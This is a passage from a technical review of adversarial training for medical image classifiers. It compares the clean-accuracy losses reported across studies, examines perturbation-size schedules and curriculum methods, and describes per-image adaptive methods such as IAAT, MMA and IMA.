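| | Messidor, 4 | MobileNetV2 | 8 | 48.5% → 44.9% | 3.6 | 24.2% (8) |
| | Messidor, 4 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 8 | 63.7% → 57.9% | 5.8 | 41.5% (8) |
| | ISIC 2017, 2 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 64.9% → 61.2% | 3.7 | 34.8% (8) |
| | ISIC 2017, 3 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 60.0% → 52.0% | 8.0 | 20.9% (8) |
| | ISIC 2017, 3 | MobileNetV2 | 8 | 57.3% → 50.6% | 6.7 | 23.2% (8) |
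| | ISIC 2017, 3 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 8 | 69.6% → 62.4% | 7.2 | 31.8% (8) |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin, 2 | ConvNeXt | 2 | 87.7% → 82.3% | 5.5 | 73.8% (4) |
| | Skin, 2 | MobileNetV2 | 2 | 85.2% → 70.2% | 15.0 | 0.2% (4) |
| | Skin, 2 | DenseNet-121 | 2 | 89.6% → 70.2% | 19.4 | 47.0% (4) |
| | Skin, 2 | ResNet-50 | 2 | 88.9% → 60.2% | 28.8 | 27.9% (4) |
| | Skin, 2 | EfficientNet-B2 | 2 | 88.0% → 46.5% | 41.5 | 7.4% (4) |
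| Mouton and colleagues | PathMNIST, 9 | Wide ResNet-16-8 | 4 | 88.6% → 76.1% | 12.5 | 57.5% (4) |
| | OctMNIST, 4 | Wide ResNet-16-8 | 4 | 82.9% → 72.6% | 10.3 | 59.0% (4) |

The results in the last column come from attacks of different strength. Dong and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack, Rodriguez and colleagues used PGD, and Neethunath and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks but called them AutoAttack. Mouton and colleagues also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, which gives a rare diagnosis as much weight as a common one.

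The 2022 figures from Rodriguez and colleagues need particular care. They give the perturbation sizes used in testing as 10, 1 and 4 without a scale. These are probably grey levels, because a change of 10 would make no sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. Before adversarial training, each of the four ResNets has the same clean accuracy on OCT images as on skin images, to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, so the accuracy losses on OCT images are uncertain. The paper averages ten runs for the ordinary networks but gives single figures, without any spread, for the adversarially trained ones.

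Some of these limits can be converted to L2 lengths by assuming that every value changes by the full amount. The length is then about 1.5 for the 2022 skin images and 3.0 for the 2025 skin images. For PathMNIST at 32 by 32 pixels it is 0.87, although the limit per value is higher. The IMA paper's comparison on COVID-19 CT slices and Li and colleagues' comparison on HAM10000 set L2 limits directly, and both mainly test adaptive perturbation sizes.

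Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022) studied cancer imaging in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, but their summary figures give the accuracy adversarial training gained on attacked images, not the accuracy it lost on clean ones. They trained VGG16, a pretrained 16-layer network, to detect malignancy in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was 75.4% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 93.6% on MRI. PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 0.004, about one grey level when pixel values run from 0 to 1, cut these to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 71.9% under an attack of the same size.

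Joel and colleagues adversarially trained networks on batches of half clean and half PGD-attacked images. This raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI, though the gains were smaller against stronger attacks. They also found that images vulnerable to small perturbations were more likely to be misclassified when clean. Removing the most vulnerable fifth of the test images raised the original networks' accuracy by 3.7 to 5.9 points. Training with a fixed perturbation size ε is therefore most demanding on the images the network is already most likely to misclassify.

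### Perturbation size and training method

In studies that vary ε while keeping the images and network the same, larger perturbations consistently reduce clean accuracy more. Mouton and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255 on all five datasets. Joel and colleagues found that beyond some perturbation size, the network stopped learning and did badly on both clean and attacked images.

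Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small perturbation improved performance on clean images. They trained a ResNet-18 on ChestX-ray14, in which one X-ray can carry several of 14 disease labels, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. On clean images, AUC was 71.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with PGD training at 8/255, and 73.6% with PGD training at 4/255. The model trained at 4/255 was less robust, though. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, its AUC was 30.4%, compared with 35.5% for the model trained at 8/255.

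They attribute the gain to the similar backgrounds and anatomy in X-rays, which let slightly perturbed copies act as useful extra training images. The amount of data may also matter, as it did for Tsipras and colleagues, since the training set held only 8,000 of the collection's 112,120 images. It is unclear whether the gain would persist if the model were trained on the whole collection.

Across studies, ε predicts very little about how much accuracy is lost. On two-class skin images, networks lost 5.5 to 7.4 points at 1/255, 5.5 to 41.5 points at 2/255, and 3.7 points at 8/255. The 3.7-point loss was for an ISIC 2017 classifier that had the lowest starting accuracy of these networks. It was only 64.9% accurate after ordinary training, about 15 points above random guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

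A finding of no loss also depends on how much robustness the training produced. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial-only training preserved clean accuracy on chest X-rays and mammograms but reduced it on lung ultrasound. They trained five models per method and plotted the results as curves. The perturbation sizes they trained with were 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. These are almost certainly in the L2 norm, because they tested the mammogram networks at sizes beyond 8.

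On that reading, and assuming single-channel images with values from 0 to 1, the limits allow root-mean-square changes of about 2.3 grey levels on the X-rays, 0.04 on the mammograms and 0.3 on the ultrasound frames. At most of the perturbation sizes tested, the mammogram network gained no more than 5 points of robust accuracy over the ordinary one, so training with such tiny perturbations sacrificed little clean accuracy but also added little robustness. It is harder to explain by perturbation size why the ultrasound classifier lost accuracy and the X-ray classifier did not. The X-ray classifier was trained with much larger changes, and both tasks had the same three classes (COVID-19, pneumonia and normal) and used the same kind of network.

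The training method moves the loss as well. Dong and colleagues compared PGD training and TRADES with MART, which puts extra weight on images the network already gets wrong, and HAT, which adds images perturbed beyond ε and labels them with an ordinarily trained network. On the two-class Messidor task with ResNet-18, the four methods form a trade-off:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
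|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.4% |
| PGD training | 58.8% | 42.1% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% |

MART looks the most robust, but its clean accuracy of 55.0% is barely better than chance for two classes. The network trained with it may classify nearly every image the same way, as two of Teymourian and colleagues' TRADES networks seem to have done.

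Dong and colleagues conclude from their ResNet-18 results that PGD training and MART are more robust than TRADES and HAT. Their results with MobileNetV2 and the wide ResNet contradict this. With both networks and on both datasets, HAT had the highest accuracy of the four methods on clean images and under AutoAttack. It lost 2.4 to 4.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 for PGD training. On four-class Messidor, HAT scored 1.7% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 but 27.5% with the smaller MobileNetV2, which suggests a problem with the ResNet-18 run.

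### Network size and architecture

Rodriguez and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, smaller networks were more robust to attacks than larger ones. A five-layer network classified 88.37% of chest X-rays correctly under a PGD attack that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.83%, although both were about 97% accurate on clean images. The researchers therefore advise hospitals that cannot use adversarial training to choose the smallest network that performs adequately.

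Adversarial training removes that pattern. From the shallowest ResNet to the deepest, clean accuracy fell by 3.4, 9.2, 12.5 and 7.0 points on chest X-rays, and by 17.4, 24.0, 32.3 and 6.5 points on OCT. On skin images, every loss was between 5.5 and 7.4 points. There is no obvious reason why a 32-layer network should lose so much more than both the 20-layer and 50-layer ones. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, and a single figure for each network and image type can't rule it out.

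In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the larger network, a wide ResNet, was more accurate than MobileNetV2 on clean and attacked images, but it lost slightly more clean accuracy under PGD training. Teymourian and colleagues' two networks also lost almost the same amount as each other on PathMNIST. A larger network may therefore improve accuracy without reducing the amount of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

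Neethunath and colleagues go further, claiming that architecture determines how well a network can be defended. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, lost 5.5 points of accuracy and kept 73.8% robust accuracy. The other four networks lost at least 15 points. The researchers attribute the two lowest robust accuracies, those of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, to design choices that save computation.

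Their results suggest that something else went wrong. After adversarial training, three networks were more accurate under the single-step FGSM attack than on clean images: 82.7% versus 60.2% for ResNet-50, 85.6% versus 70.2% for DenseNet-121 and 80.8% versus 46.5% for EfficientNet-B2. ResNet-50 was also more accurate under 20-step PGD (66.2%) than with no attack. Attacks should lower accuracy, so either they were not working properly or the classifiers were no longer handling clean images properly. On clean images, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

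One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages collected during training. If training uses only attacked images, the stored averages fit those images and may be wrong for clean ones. The four networks with large losses all use batch normalisation, whereas ConvNeXt normalises each image separately. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) use separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images to avoid this mismatch. Recomputing the averages on clean images would test the idea with little computation. The ranking of architectures is weak evidence until someone runs that test and repeats the training, because each figure comes from a single run.

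### Classes, modality, data and pretraining

The loss does not consistently grow with the number of classes. On Messidor, ResNet-18 lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy with two classes and 3.3 with four. On ISIC 2017, the loss was 3.7 points with two classes and 8.0 with three. The Messidor test set has only 240 photographs, so the 3.3-point loss amounts to eight images.

Comparisons between modalities, such as X-ray and OCT, are hard to interpret because researchers often change ε along with the images. Rodriguez and colleagues trained with ε = 10/255 on OCT images and 1/255 on skin images, so the larger losses on OCT may be due entirely to the larger ε. Mouton and colleagues kept the network, image size and ε the same and still found losses from about 2 to 12 points across five datasets. The choice of dataset therefore matters, but these datasets also differ in size and number of classes,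 so modality may not be the cause.

The same study gives direct evidence that medical classifiers use the fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues blame for the trade-off. Mouton and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. For each training image it classified correctly, they picked a random class and altered the image by at most 4/255 until the network assigned it to that class. They then trained a second network from scratch on the altered images, with the random classes as labels. To a pathologist, these would look like ordinary tissue images with meaningless labels, because only the tiny perturbations linked the images to their labels.

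On clean test images with the correct labels, the second network had a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, only two points below the network trained with TRADES. Fragile patterns therefore carry diagnostic information. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the lost accuracy comes from no longer using these patterns, since adversarial training can also fail in other ways.

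The evidence on whether accuracy loss grows with dataset size is mixed. In the 2026 study, PathMNIST, with about 107,000 images, had the largest loss, and the 8,000 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 had none. This fits the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that the loss grows as data become plentiful. But a ResNet-18 trained on 960 Messidor photographs lost 12.5 points on the two-class task. Settling the question would require training on increasing fractions of one medical dataset while holding everything else fixed.

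There is even less evidence on pretraining. Joel and colleagues started from a pretrained network, Rodriguez and colleagues started from random weights, and Mouton and colleagues avoided pretraining because it would bring in features from other images. None of them trained the same network adversarially with and without pretraining, so its effect on the accuracy loss is unknown.

### Which errors increase?

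The clinical effect of lower accuracy depends on whether the classifier misses more disease or raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose 10,000 people have a skin lesion photographed, and 500 of them have cancer. A two-point drop in accuracy means 200 more errors, which would lower specificity by 2.1 points if they were all false alarms, or sensitivity by 40 points if they were all missed cancers.

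Overall accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but Neethunath and colleagues also report the F1 score, which makes it possible to work out both rates. If TP is the number of malignant lesions that the classifier catches,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + total errors)

After adversarial training, ConvNeXt classified 82.27% of 660 test images correctly and got 117 wrong. Its F1 score of 0.8175 implies that it correctly identified 262 malignant lesions. If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, it contains about 300 malignant and 360 benign lesions. On that assumption, ConvNeXt missed about 38 cancers and raised about 79 false alarms, for a sensitivity of about 87.3% and a specificity of about 78.1%.

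The next table shows this calculation on clean images for all five networks, before and after adversarial training, with the resulting rates applied to the 10,000 people at a prevalence of 5%.

| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 93.0% → 87.3% | 83.3% → 78.1% | 35 → 63 | 1,583 → 2,085 | 83.8% → 78.5% |
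| DenseNet-121 | 86.7% → 37.3% | 91.9% → 97.5% | 67 → 313 | 765 → 238 | 91.7% → 94.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.7% → 36.3% | 88.1% → 98.3% | 92 → 318 | 1,135 → 158 | 87.7% → 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% → 24.7% | 88.3% → 89.7% | 52 → 377 | 1,108 → 976 | 88.4% → 86.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.3% → 83.3% | 87.8% → 15.8% | 58 → 83 | 1,161 → 7,996 | 87.8% → 19.2% |

After adversarial training, MobileNetV2 would miss more than three times as many cancers, yet its accuracy in this population would rise from 87.7% to 95.2%. Healthy people outnumber cancer patients 19 to 1, so the drop in false alarms raises accuracy more than the additional missed cancers lower it. A program that labelled every lesion benign would be 95.0% accurate. EfficientNet-B2 errs toward false alarms instead and would send about 8,000 healthy people for further tests.

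Four of these five networks show the warning signs or the near-total lack of robustness described above, so their rates are more useful for showing what an accuracy figure can hide than for predicting the effects of sound adversarial training. ConvNeXt is the more realistic case. Its accuracy on the test set falls by only 5.5 points, but missed cancers rise by about 80% and false alarms by about a third.

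Part of such a change can come from the cutoff at which the classifier calls a lesion malignant. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, and MobileNetV2's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. With a lower cutoff, it would catch many of the cancers it now misses but raise more false alarms. Changing the cutoff would not fix ResNet-50, which ranks malignant lesions below benign ones more often than not. ConvNeXt's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so a clinic could lower the cutoff until the model again caught 93% of cancers, but false alarms would then rise above 2,085.

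Balanced accuracy also obscures which kind of error increased, though less severely. With two classes, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a ten-point loss could mean that both fell by ten points or that sensitivity alone fell by twenty.

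## Does it help to make the attacks harder gradually during training?

A training schedule starts with weak attacks and strengthens them over time in the same way for every image. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a network learns from easy examples before hard ones. On everyday photographs, schedules have helped most when training starts from a network with ordinary pretrained weights, as it usually does in medicine. There is little evidence from medical images. A 2026 master's thesis reports a gain, but only over a network that had no adversarial training.

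A schedule can change four things:

- the perturbation size ε, so that attacked images start close to the originals and move further away;
- the number of PGD steps, so that the attack searches the same region more thoroughly;
- how close the attack must come to the highest loss in that region before it stops;
- the share of attacked images in each batch, which has much the same effect as raising the weight α in mixed training.

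Bai and colleagues note that in 2017 Kurakin and colleagues controlled this share to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

The simplest schedule for ε is a straight line. If t is the epoch (one pass through the training images) and T is the epoch at which ε reaches its final value,

ε(t) = ε_final · min(t/T, 1)

With a final size of 8/255 and T = 8, an 11-epoch run looks like this:

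| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε in grey levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### Adding attack steps

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) kept ε at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and raised the number of PGD steps from zero to seven. The step length was ε divided by the number of steps, so even the one-step attack could move a pixel value by the full eight levels.

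To decide when to add a step, the training procedure measures the share of validation images (images held out from training) that withstand every attack used so far. It does this after each epoch. If the share has not risen for 10 epochs, the procedure restores the weights from the best epoch and adds one step.

Their complete method gave a ResNet-50 a robust accuracy of 65.93%, compared with 45.39% for training with seven steps throughout. They counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps. Clean accuracy was 88.49%, about six percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

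The schedule alone does not explain this gain, because without the method's two other components it reached only 41.09%, four points below the seven-step baseline. Cai and colleagues attribute this shortfall to forgetting. On photographs of house numbers, one network withstood nearly all six-step attacks after training with seven steps, but fewer than 10% of them once training moved to nine steps.

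To prevent forgetting, they mixed attacks of every strength used so far into each batch. This helped against attacks of up to seven steps, but robust accuracy against the full set of attacks fell to 2.85% because the network had learned to resist almost nothing stronger than the attacks used in training.

Cai and colleagues saw the large gain only when they also rounded each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. Each level spans about 16 ordinary grey levels, so an 8/255 attack can rarely move a value beyond the neighbouring level. Rounding also hides the gradient from an attacker who doesn't work around it, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had already broken rounding when it was used as the only defence. Rounding would be an odd choice for radiology because it could erase a faint nodule.

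### Stopping the attack early

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot. They measure how much room the attack has left to raise the loss:

c(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. For each pixel value, the formula multiplies the size of the gradient by the distance the value can still move in the direction that raises the loss, then adds up the results. When c is zero, following the gradient cannot strengthen the attack any further within ε.

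PGD stops perturbing an image once c falls below a threshold. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the threshold falls linearly from 0.5 at the start of training to zero at epoch 100 and stays there for the last 20 epochs. Unlike the rule of Cai and colleagues, this schedule depends only on the epoch, not on how well the network is doing. The perturbation size stays at 8/255 throughout.

Wang and colleagues based the method on an experiment in which replacing PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. They then compared their schedule with fixed PGD training and with Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The last column below shows accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss.

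| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Fixed PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | Cai and colleagues | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8 layers | Wang and colleagues | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | Fixed PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Cai and colleagues | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | Wang and colleagues | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

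Both schedules raised clean accuracy by about six points on the small network but lowered it on the large one, by ten points with Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The robustness gain from Wang and colleagues' schedule was more consistent but small, at two to three points under PGD and less than one under Carlini–Wagner. It also shrank as they reduced the training perturbation size towards 2/255, where the attack's optimization problem is easier to solve. Several of the medical studies trained at 1/255 to 4/255, so they might have gained little from such a schedule.

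*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that someone has to choose the timing for both schedules. It proposes stopping each attack near the decision boundary instead. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to reach that point, so the attacks become harder without a preset schedule.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Medical classifiers usually start with weights learned from everyday photographs. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), for example, uses as its baseline a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for X-ray findings. The new layer starts with random weights, so full-strength attacks from the first batch may damage the useful but fragile pretrained filters before the layer has learned to use them.

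In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found signs of this on everyday photographs. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks fixed at 4/255, accuracy didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on a collection of varied objects, epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy, but this doesn't show that the delay caused it, since stronger attacks could produce both.

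Their remedy is to train on clean images until epoch 12, raise ε in a straight line until epoch 37, and hold it there:

ε(t) = ε_final · (t − 12)/25 for epochs 12 to 37

For a final size of 8/255, ε grows by 0.32 grey levels per epoch. It is 2.56 levels at epoch 20 and 5.76 at epoch 30. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the schedule with six pretrained networks on five datasets. Averaged over the 30 combinations, their results are:

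| Final ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Fixed size | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| 4/255 | Schedule | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | Fixed size | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| 8/255 | Schedule | 69.3% | 21.7% |

Much of this improvement comes from runs that failed when the perturbation size was fixed. A ConvNeXt trained with a fixed size of 4/255 reached only 7.6% clean accuracy and 4.5% robust accuracy on aircraft types. The schedule raised these to 78.4% and 38.0%.

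Where fixed-size training already worked, the schedule tended to raise clean accuracy but lower robustness. On dog breeds, the same ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 78.4% on clean images but fell from 31.6% to 26.3% under attack. Fixed-size training gave the higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255.

The timing matters a great deal. These are results for one transformer, Swin, on car models at 4/255:

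| ε starts to rise | ε reaches 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | Epoch 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Jumping from clean images to full-strength attacks at epoch 12 made the classifier unusable. Increasing the attack strength too late left little time for training at full strength, and the classifier was much less robust. The schedule that ran from epoch 5 to epoch 25 produced a classifier that was 5.4 points more robust than the one from the recommended schedule, but 3.6 points less accurate on clean images. The choice of schedule therefore also affects the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

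The schedule seems to help partly because the models are pretrained. Ngnawé and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 gained about 30 points of clean accuracy at 4/255, but they cite earlier work by Pang and colleagues in which a linear rise in ε did little for residual networks trained from random weights. Vision transformers are an exception, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that a linear rise helped them even when they were trained from random weights.

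Where robust pretrained weights exist, starting from them works even better than making the attacks harder gradually. An adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt, fine-tuned on aircraft types at a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, matched the scheduled network's clean accuracy (78.3%) and had 62.0% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the scheduled network.

None of these datasets is medical, and all have at least 100 classes, far more than most diagnostic tasks have. Still, raising ε gradually would be easy to try on medical images. It might have helped Joel and colleagues' pretrained network, which stopped learning at larger perturbation sizes, and Rodriguez and colleagues' networks, which apparently went from clean images to full-strength attacks in one step.

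### Raising the share of attacked images

Gudemaranahalli Rajkumar (2026), in *Curriculum-based adversarial training for robust deep learning models in medical image classification*, a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, tested a gradual training schedule with a DenseNet-121 on two tasks, detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays and sorting kidney CT images into several classes. The training started with clean images and then added a growing proportion of images altered by five gradient-based attacks: FGSM, PGD and three close relatives (BIM, MIFGSM and APGD).

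The adversarially trained networks were about 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the clean-trained ones on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with comparable accuracy on clean images alone. The abstract gives no separate robust accuracy, perturbation size or mixing ratio, and without these the gain is hard to interpret. If a share s of the test images is attacked,

mixed accuracy = (1 − s) · clean accuracy + s · robust accuracy

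Suppose clean accuracy stays the same and mixed accuracy rises by 11 points. Robust accuracy must have risen by 55 points if a fifth of the images were attacked, by 22 if half were, and by about 14 if four-fifths were. The final robust accuracy is still unknown, because a 22-point rise could take a classifier from 0% to 22% or from 60% to 82%.

Mixed accuracy can also rise while robust accuracy falls. For the ConvNeXt on dog breeds, accuracy on a test set of half clean and half attacked images would rise from 50.3% to 52.4%, although robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The measure Ngnawé and colleagues prefer, the average accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to ε, has the same weakness. It rose from 50.6% to 53.2% on that task.

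The thesis compares its schedule with clean training, so the reported gain shows the effect of adversarial training as a whole. Finding out whether gradually raising the share of attacked images helped would require training the same DenseNet-121 with a constant share and testing both networks under the same attacks.

### Images near a class boundary

The two scans described earlier, with and without a faint nodule, have overlapping neighbourhoods once ε exceeds 6/255. Under Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule with a final size of 8/255, that happens at epoch 31. Before then, the network can learn to separate the scans without conflict, and it may keep some of that clean accuracy afterwards. From epoch 31 onwards, no classifier can satisfy the training objective for both scans, just as if ε had been 8/255 from the start.

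Changing the number of steps or the share of attacked images doesn't remove the conflict either, because the permitted region stays the same. A lower final ε would remove it, but every other image would then get less protection, including those far from any boundary. Ma and Liang object to a uniform size for this reason, arguing that images at different distances from the boundary should have different amounts of noise. Some methods combine gradual changes during training with an ε that can differ between images. For example, IAAT has a warm-up phase, and in IMA the margins grow during training.

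## Can the size be fitted to each image's distance from the decision boundary?

Several methods give each training image its own perturbation size, based on an estimate of the image's distance from the decision boundary. On everyday photographs, these methods keep more clean accuracy than training with a large fixed size. For medical classification, the main evidence comes from one collection of CT slices. On those slices, training with a well-chosen fixed size did about as well as the best of these methods.

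The overlap argument implies that an image close to another class should get a small ε, while an image far from other classes can take a large one. Nobody knows the true distances, so the methods instead measure each image's distance to the decision boundary of a network, usually the one they are training.

### Three trial sizes

IAAT, the method that Balaji and colleagues published in 2019, stores a size for every training image and updates it each epoch. It tries up to three sizes in order:

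1. It attacks the image with PGD at the stored size plus a small increment γ. If the network still gives the right answer, this larger size becomes the candidate.
2. If that attack succeeds, it attacks again at the stored size. If the network now gives the right answer, the stored size is the candidate.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is the stored size minus γ, which the method adopts without testing it.

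The new size is a weighted average of the old size and the candidate:

ε_new = (1 − β) · ε_old + β · ε_candidate

The weight β smooths the changes, so one lucky or unlucky attack can't move the size far. For example, if an image has a stored size of 8 grey levels, γ is 2 and β is 0.1, the size rises to 8.2 when the network withstands an attack at 10. If the network withstands 8 but not 10, the size stays at 8, and if it withstands neither, the size falls to 7.8.

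IAAT then attacks the image again at the new size and trains on the result. It therefore runs two or three PGD attacks per image in each epoch, while fixed-size training runs one. If the network misclassifies the clean image, IAAT trains on the clean image alone.

A network with random weights gets most images wrong, so under this rule the perturbation sizes would shrink rapidly before it had learned anything. IAAT therefore starts with a warm-up, usually ten epochs on CIFAR-10, in which every image gets the same perturbation size. The table compares IAAT with fixed-size training under a PGD attack of 1,000 steps at 8/255.

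| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed size | 83.20% | 42.36% |
| | IAAT without warm-up | 89.62% | 38.08% |
| | IAAT with warm-up | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Fixed size | 86.85% | 44.84% |
| | IAAT with warm-up | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed size | 55.11% | 19.91% |
| | IAAT with warm-up | 63.90% | 17.11% |

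On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, IAAT raised clean accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points. A smaller fixed size would also have raised clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed size from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted the trade-off curve. IAAT achieved a better trade-off than the fixed sizes, with or without the warm-up. This rules out the possibility that IAAT merely trained with smaller perturbations on average, which a comparison with one fixed size could not do.

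They did not publish such a curve for ImageNet. There they compared IAAT only with a fixed size of 16/255, using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Attack size in grey levels | Fixed size of 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

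IAAT is better up to 8 grey levels and worse from 12 upwards. A network trained at a fixed 8/255 might well show the same pattern, so these figures don't show how much of it comes from fitting the size to each image and how much from training with smaller sizes.

IAAT also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 19 common kinds of corruption, from 73.73% to 78.82% with ResNet-18. Its effect on accuracy under attacks computed on another network was less consistent, with a drop from 62.77% to 58.20% for the wide ResNet. All these tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be too high for both methods.

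### Searching for the boundary

IAAT tests only whether an attack of a given size succeeds. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding, Sharma and colleagues developed at about the same time, looks for the point where the altered image crosses the decision boundary. *System and method for max-margin adversarial training* (2023), a patent on the method, describes creating an adversarial example at a set distance from the clean image, then searching along the straight line through the two for the crossing point. Lowering the loss at that point widens the margin between the clean image and the boundary.

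Friendly adversarial training, from the 2020 paper *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stops each PGD attack near the decision boundary, and a setting called τ allows a few more steps. The distance the attack has moved the image by then is in effect the image's perturbation size for that batch, though the method doesn't store it.

MMA's inventors reported a robust accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Croce and Hein (2020) measured about 41% with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks*. A network trained at a fixed perturbation size scored about 44% in the same evaluation and was more accurate on clean images. That network was larger, so the comparison doesn't prove that MMA is worse, but it removes the evidence that MMA was more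 robust.

MMA looks better in a comparison that uses one architecture. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Ma and Liang, who developed the loss-based method of 2022, compares it with mixed training at a fixed size. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with a maximum L2 perturbation size of 1.0. MMA had 88.02% clean accuracy and mixed training had 83.25%, but under an attack of size 0.5 they were almost equal, at 66.19% and 66.69%.

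### How IMA enlarges a margin step by step

Ma and Liang argue that the best training attack stops right at the decision boundary. The network learns little from a smaller perturbation, and a larger one may change the image's true class but not its label. They also argue that MMA overestimates margins, because a long attack can land well beyond the boundary, and the line back to the clean image may then cross the boundary far from the point closest to that image. IMA tries to avoid this by starting with a small perturbation and enlarging it in small steps.

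IMA stores a size εᵢ for each image i and initially sets it to Δ, a fixed expansion step. In each epoch it does the following:

1. It classifies the clean image. If the answer is wrong, it trains on the clean image alone.
2. If the answer is right, it runs up to 20 steps of PGD within εᵢ, each a fifth of εᵢ long, and checks the network's answer after every step.
3. If a step changes the answer, the boundary lies between the last two points. IMA takes the midpoint, checks which side it is on, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats this ten times. This is bisection, and it locates the crossing to within about a thousandth of the step.
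4. It trains on the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on the attacked one, which is mixed training with equal weights.
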